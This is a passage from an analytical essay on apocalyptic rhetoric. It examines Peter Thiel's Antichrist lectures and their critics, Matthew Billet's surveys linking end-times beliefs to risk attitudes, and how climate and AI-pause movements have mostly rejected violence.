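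### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel repeats the pattern more literally than anyone Dotson describes. He co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, and he identifies as a Christian. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the tyrant whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) quotes him as saying that in this century the Antichrist "is a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and is "someone like Greta [Thunberg] or Eliezer [Yudkowsky]".

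Thiel also called the two of them and Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, takes him to mean that they serve the Antichrist without knowing it.

Thiel had explained the reasoning in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024. He began with two novels from the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist comes to rule the world. Neither novel convincingly explains how the Antichrist gains power. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons have since made such a takeover plausible. In his account, the Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon, and people frightened enough of destruction would accept a world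 state that promised them "peace and safety", a phrase from the first letter to the Thessalonians.

Thiel thought such a state would have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere" to stop people from building dangerous AI. He also expected it to have high taxes, because nobody could move away. AFP reports that in the lectures he said it was "quite difficult to hide one's money" and saw financial regulation as a sign that a world government was emerging.

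His fear of world government deserves an answer even from people who reject his theology. To enforce a worldwide halt to AI development, governments would have to inspect data centres and track chips, and if training became cheap enough, they would have to watch many more people. Bostrom has written about the global governance and intensive policing that some technologies might require, though he also discusses the danger of tyranny.

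But a treaty does not create a world state. International inspectors have visited nuclear plants for decades without governing the countries that own them. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about climate policy in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* (2026), writing that national legislatures and courts carry out the Paris Agreement and that voters can remove the governments responsible. Thiel is also wrong about science, since Thunberg tells politicians to listen to scientists and Yudkowsky wants to stop only one technology.

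Other critics reply that the theory suits Thiel's interests. Arc sums up his Antichrist as "anyone who opposes people like Peter Thiel". Lichtenberg points out that Palantir's business depends on light regulation. Showing that Thiel benefits from the theory doesn't refute it, just as the same objection didn't refute Andreessen.

Lichtenberg's more serious objection is that Thiel's theory shuts down debate. People can compromise with an opponent they think is wrong about a carbon price, but hardly with one they believe is helping the Antichrist. Critics of the climate and AI movements say that talk of extinction also makes compromise look unforgivable. However, Reason reports that Thiel refused to give his audience a formula for resistance and told them to think for themselves.

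Thiel is an avertive apocalypticist in Wojcik's sense, because he believes that a catastrophe is approaching and that people can still avoid it by choosing well. He also passes Jones's test for religious influence more easily than the people he accuses, since he cites specific Bible passages. He uses the idea of the katechon, or restrainer, and names the United States as the natural candidate for both the katechon and the Antichrist. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife observes that Paul never says what the restraining force is, so readers can decide for themselves.

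In *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay in the conservative religious journal *First Things*, Peter Thiel and Sam Wolfe find the Antichrist hidden in Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, on an island run by a secretive research college. Gizmodo quotes Thiel as saying that in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist. If the Antichrist can be a scientist in one century and an enemy of science in another, it seems that anyone could be a suspect.

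Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports that Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous". According to the National Catholic Reporter, the Catholic universities first associated with the event denied any official involvement.

In July he and Wolfe published *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things, which argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times. They think Benedict suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic. Lichtenberg presents the essay as an attack on people who would regulate technology and the climate. That reading fits the lectures, but the essay doesn't mention regulation, Thunberg or Yudkowsky. They write that young people "understand and fear" the dangers of climate change and AI, which is more generous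 than calling them "legionnaires".

### Billet's surveys

The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues measured how beliefs about the end of the world relate to what people want done about global dangers. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a main study with 1,409. Their participants included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

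Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. According to PsyPost, Billet's team suspected that this lumped different beliefs together, so it also examined whether people thought humans or divine forces would cause the end, whether they thought they had a part in it, and whether they expected something good to follow. Nearly a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime, according to IFLScience. UC Irvine reports that such beliefs generally weakened with age, though not among evangelical Protestants or Muslims.

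The team then asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw more risk and supported more extreme action to prevent it. People who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention.

This supports part of Flannery's argument, since she would expect it of people who leave the end to God. It counts against her broader claim that apocalyptic thinking makes secular audiences passive too. However, the surveys show only that the beliefs and attitudes are correlated. People who already want drastic climate action may come to believe that the end is near, or something else, such as reading a lot of bad news, may cause both.

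The surveys are also weak evidence of a threat to democracy, because "extreme action" need not be undemocratic. One example IFLScience gives is devoting 10 per cent of American GDP to a danger, which Congress could vote to do. The United States spent a much larger share on the Second World War and still held elections in 1942 and 1944. To test Hulme's worry, researchers would have to ask people whether they would postpone an election or jail opponents to prevent a disaster.

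Billet told DW that people can better tolerate frightening threats if they believe they have a part in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow it. This belief may well help them cope, but it may also lead them to do less to prevent the threat. The hope of a utopia, which most climate and AI campaigners don't have, could then be dangerous because it makes people too calm.

### Violence and its rejection

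Boudry argues in Breakthrough Journal that few people really believe in climate doom, because if they did, they would be committing acts of eco-terrorism. But a sincere believer could think that violence is wrong, or that it would turn the public against the cause. Tens of millions of Americans believe that abortion kills a child, and nearly all of them only vote, pray and protest. Still, anti-abortion extremists have murdered at least eleven people since 1993, at or near clinics, at home or at church.

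The environmental record looks similar. Flannery writes that most members of Earth First! and other radical environmentalists have rejected violence against people. In 1998 the Earth Liberation Front, a more extreme network, set fires at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, that caused about $12 million in damage but killed nobody. Kaczynski, however, killed three people while acting alone.

Extinction Rebellion makes non-violence one of its ten principles. The police made more than 1,100 arrests during its London protests in April 2019, mostly of people who had blocked roads and bridges. When protesters from another group, Just Stop Oil, threw soup at a painting in the National Gallery, it landed on the protective glass. Protesters like these break the law, and a commuter stuck behind a roadblock may not feel that they respect other people's rights. But they usually wait for the police and go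 to court, which a group that rejected the state's authority would have little reason to do.

The worst violence on the AI side is the six deaths that authorities tie to the Zizians, but Brennan doesn't attribute those deaths to fear of AI. PauseAI and Stop AI both commit to non-violence, although Stop AI's blockades break the law.

Yudkowsky rejects violence by individuals, but he wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that countries enforcing a treaty against dangerous AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He would leave that decision to governments, which already threaten force over nuclear weapons. The strike would still kill the people inside, though, and attacking a nuclear power could start a war. This proposal comes closer than anything else in the AI doom movement to the reasoning Cohn feared, in which the stakes are so high that almost any harm seems acceptable.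 However, people who disagree can argue against the treaty before a government signs it, an opportunity Müntzer's followers did not have.

A movement's rules also can't bind people who never join it. Kaczynski belonged to no organisation, and someone who reads online that a company is about to kill every child on earth may not read the part about non-violence. If ten million people believed the warning and one in a million of them turned violent, there would be ten attackers. That risk grows with the audience even if the warning is true and everyone who gives it condemns violence.
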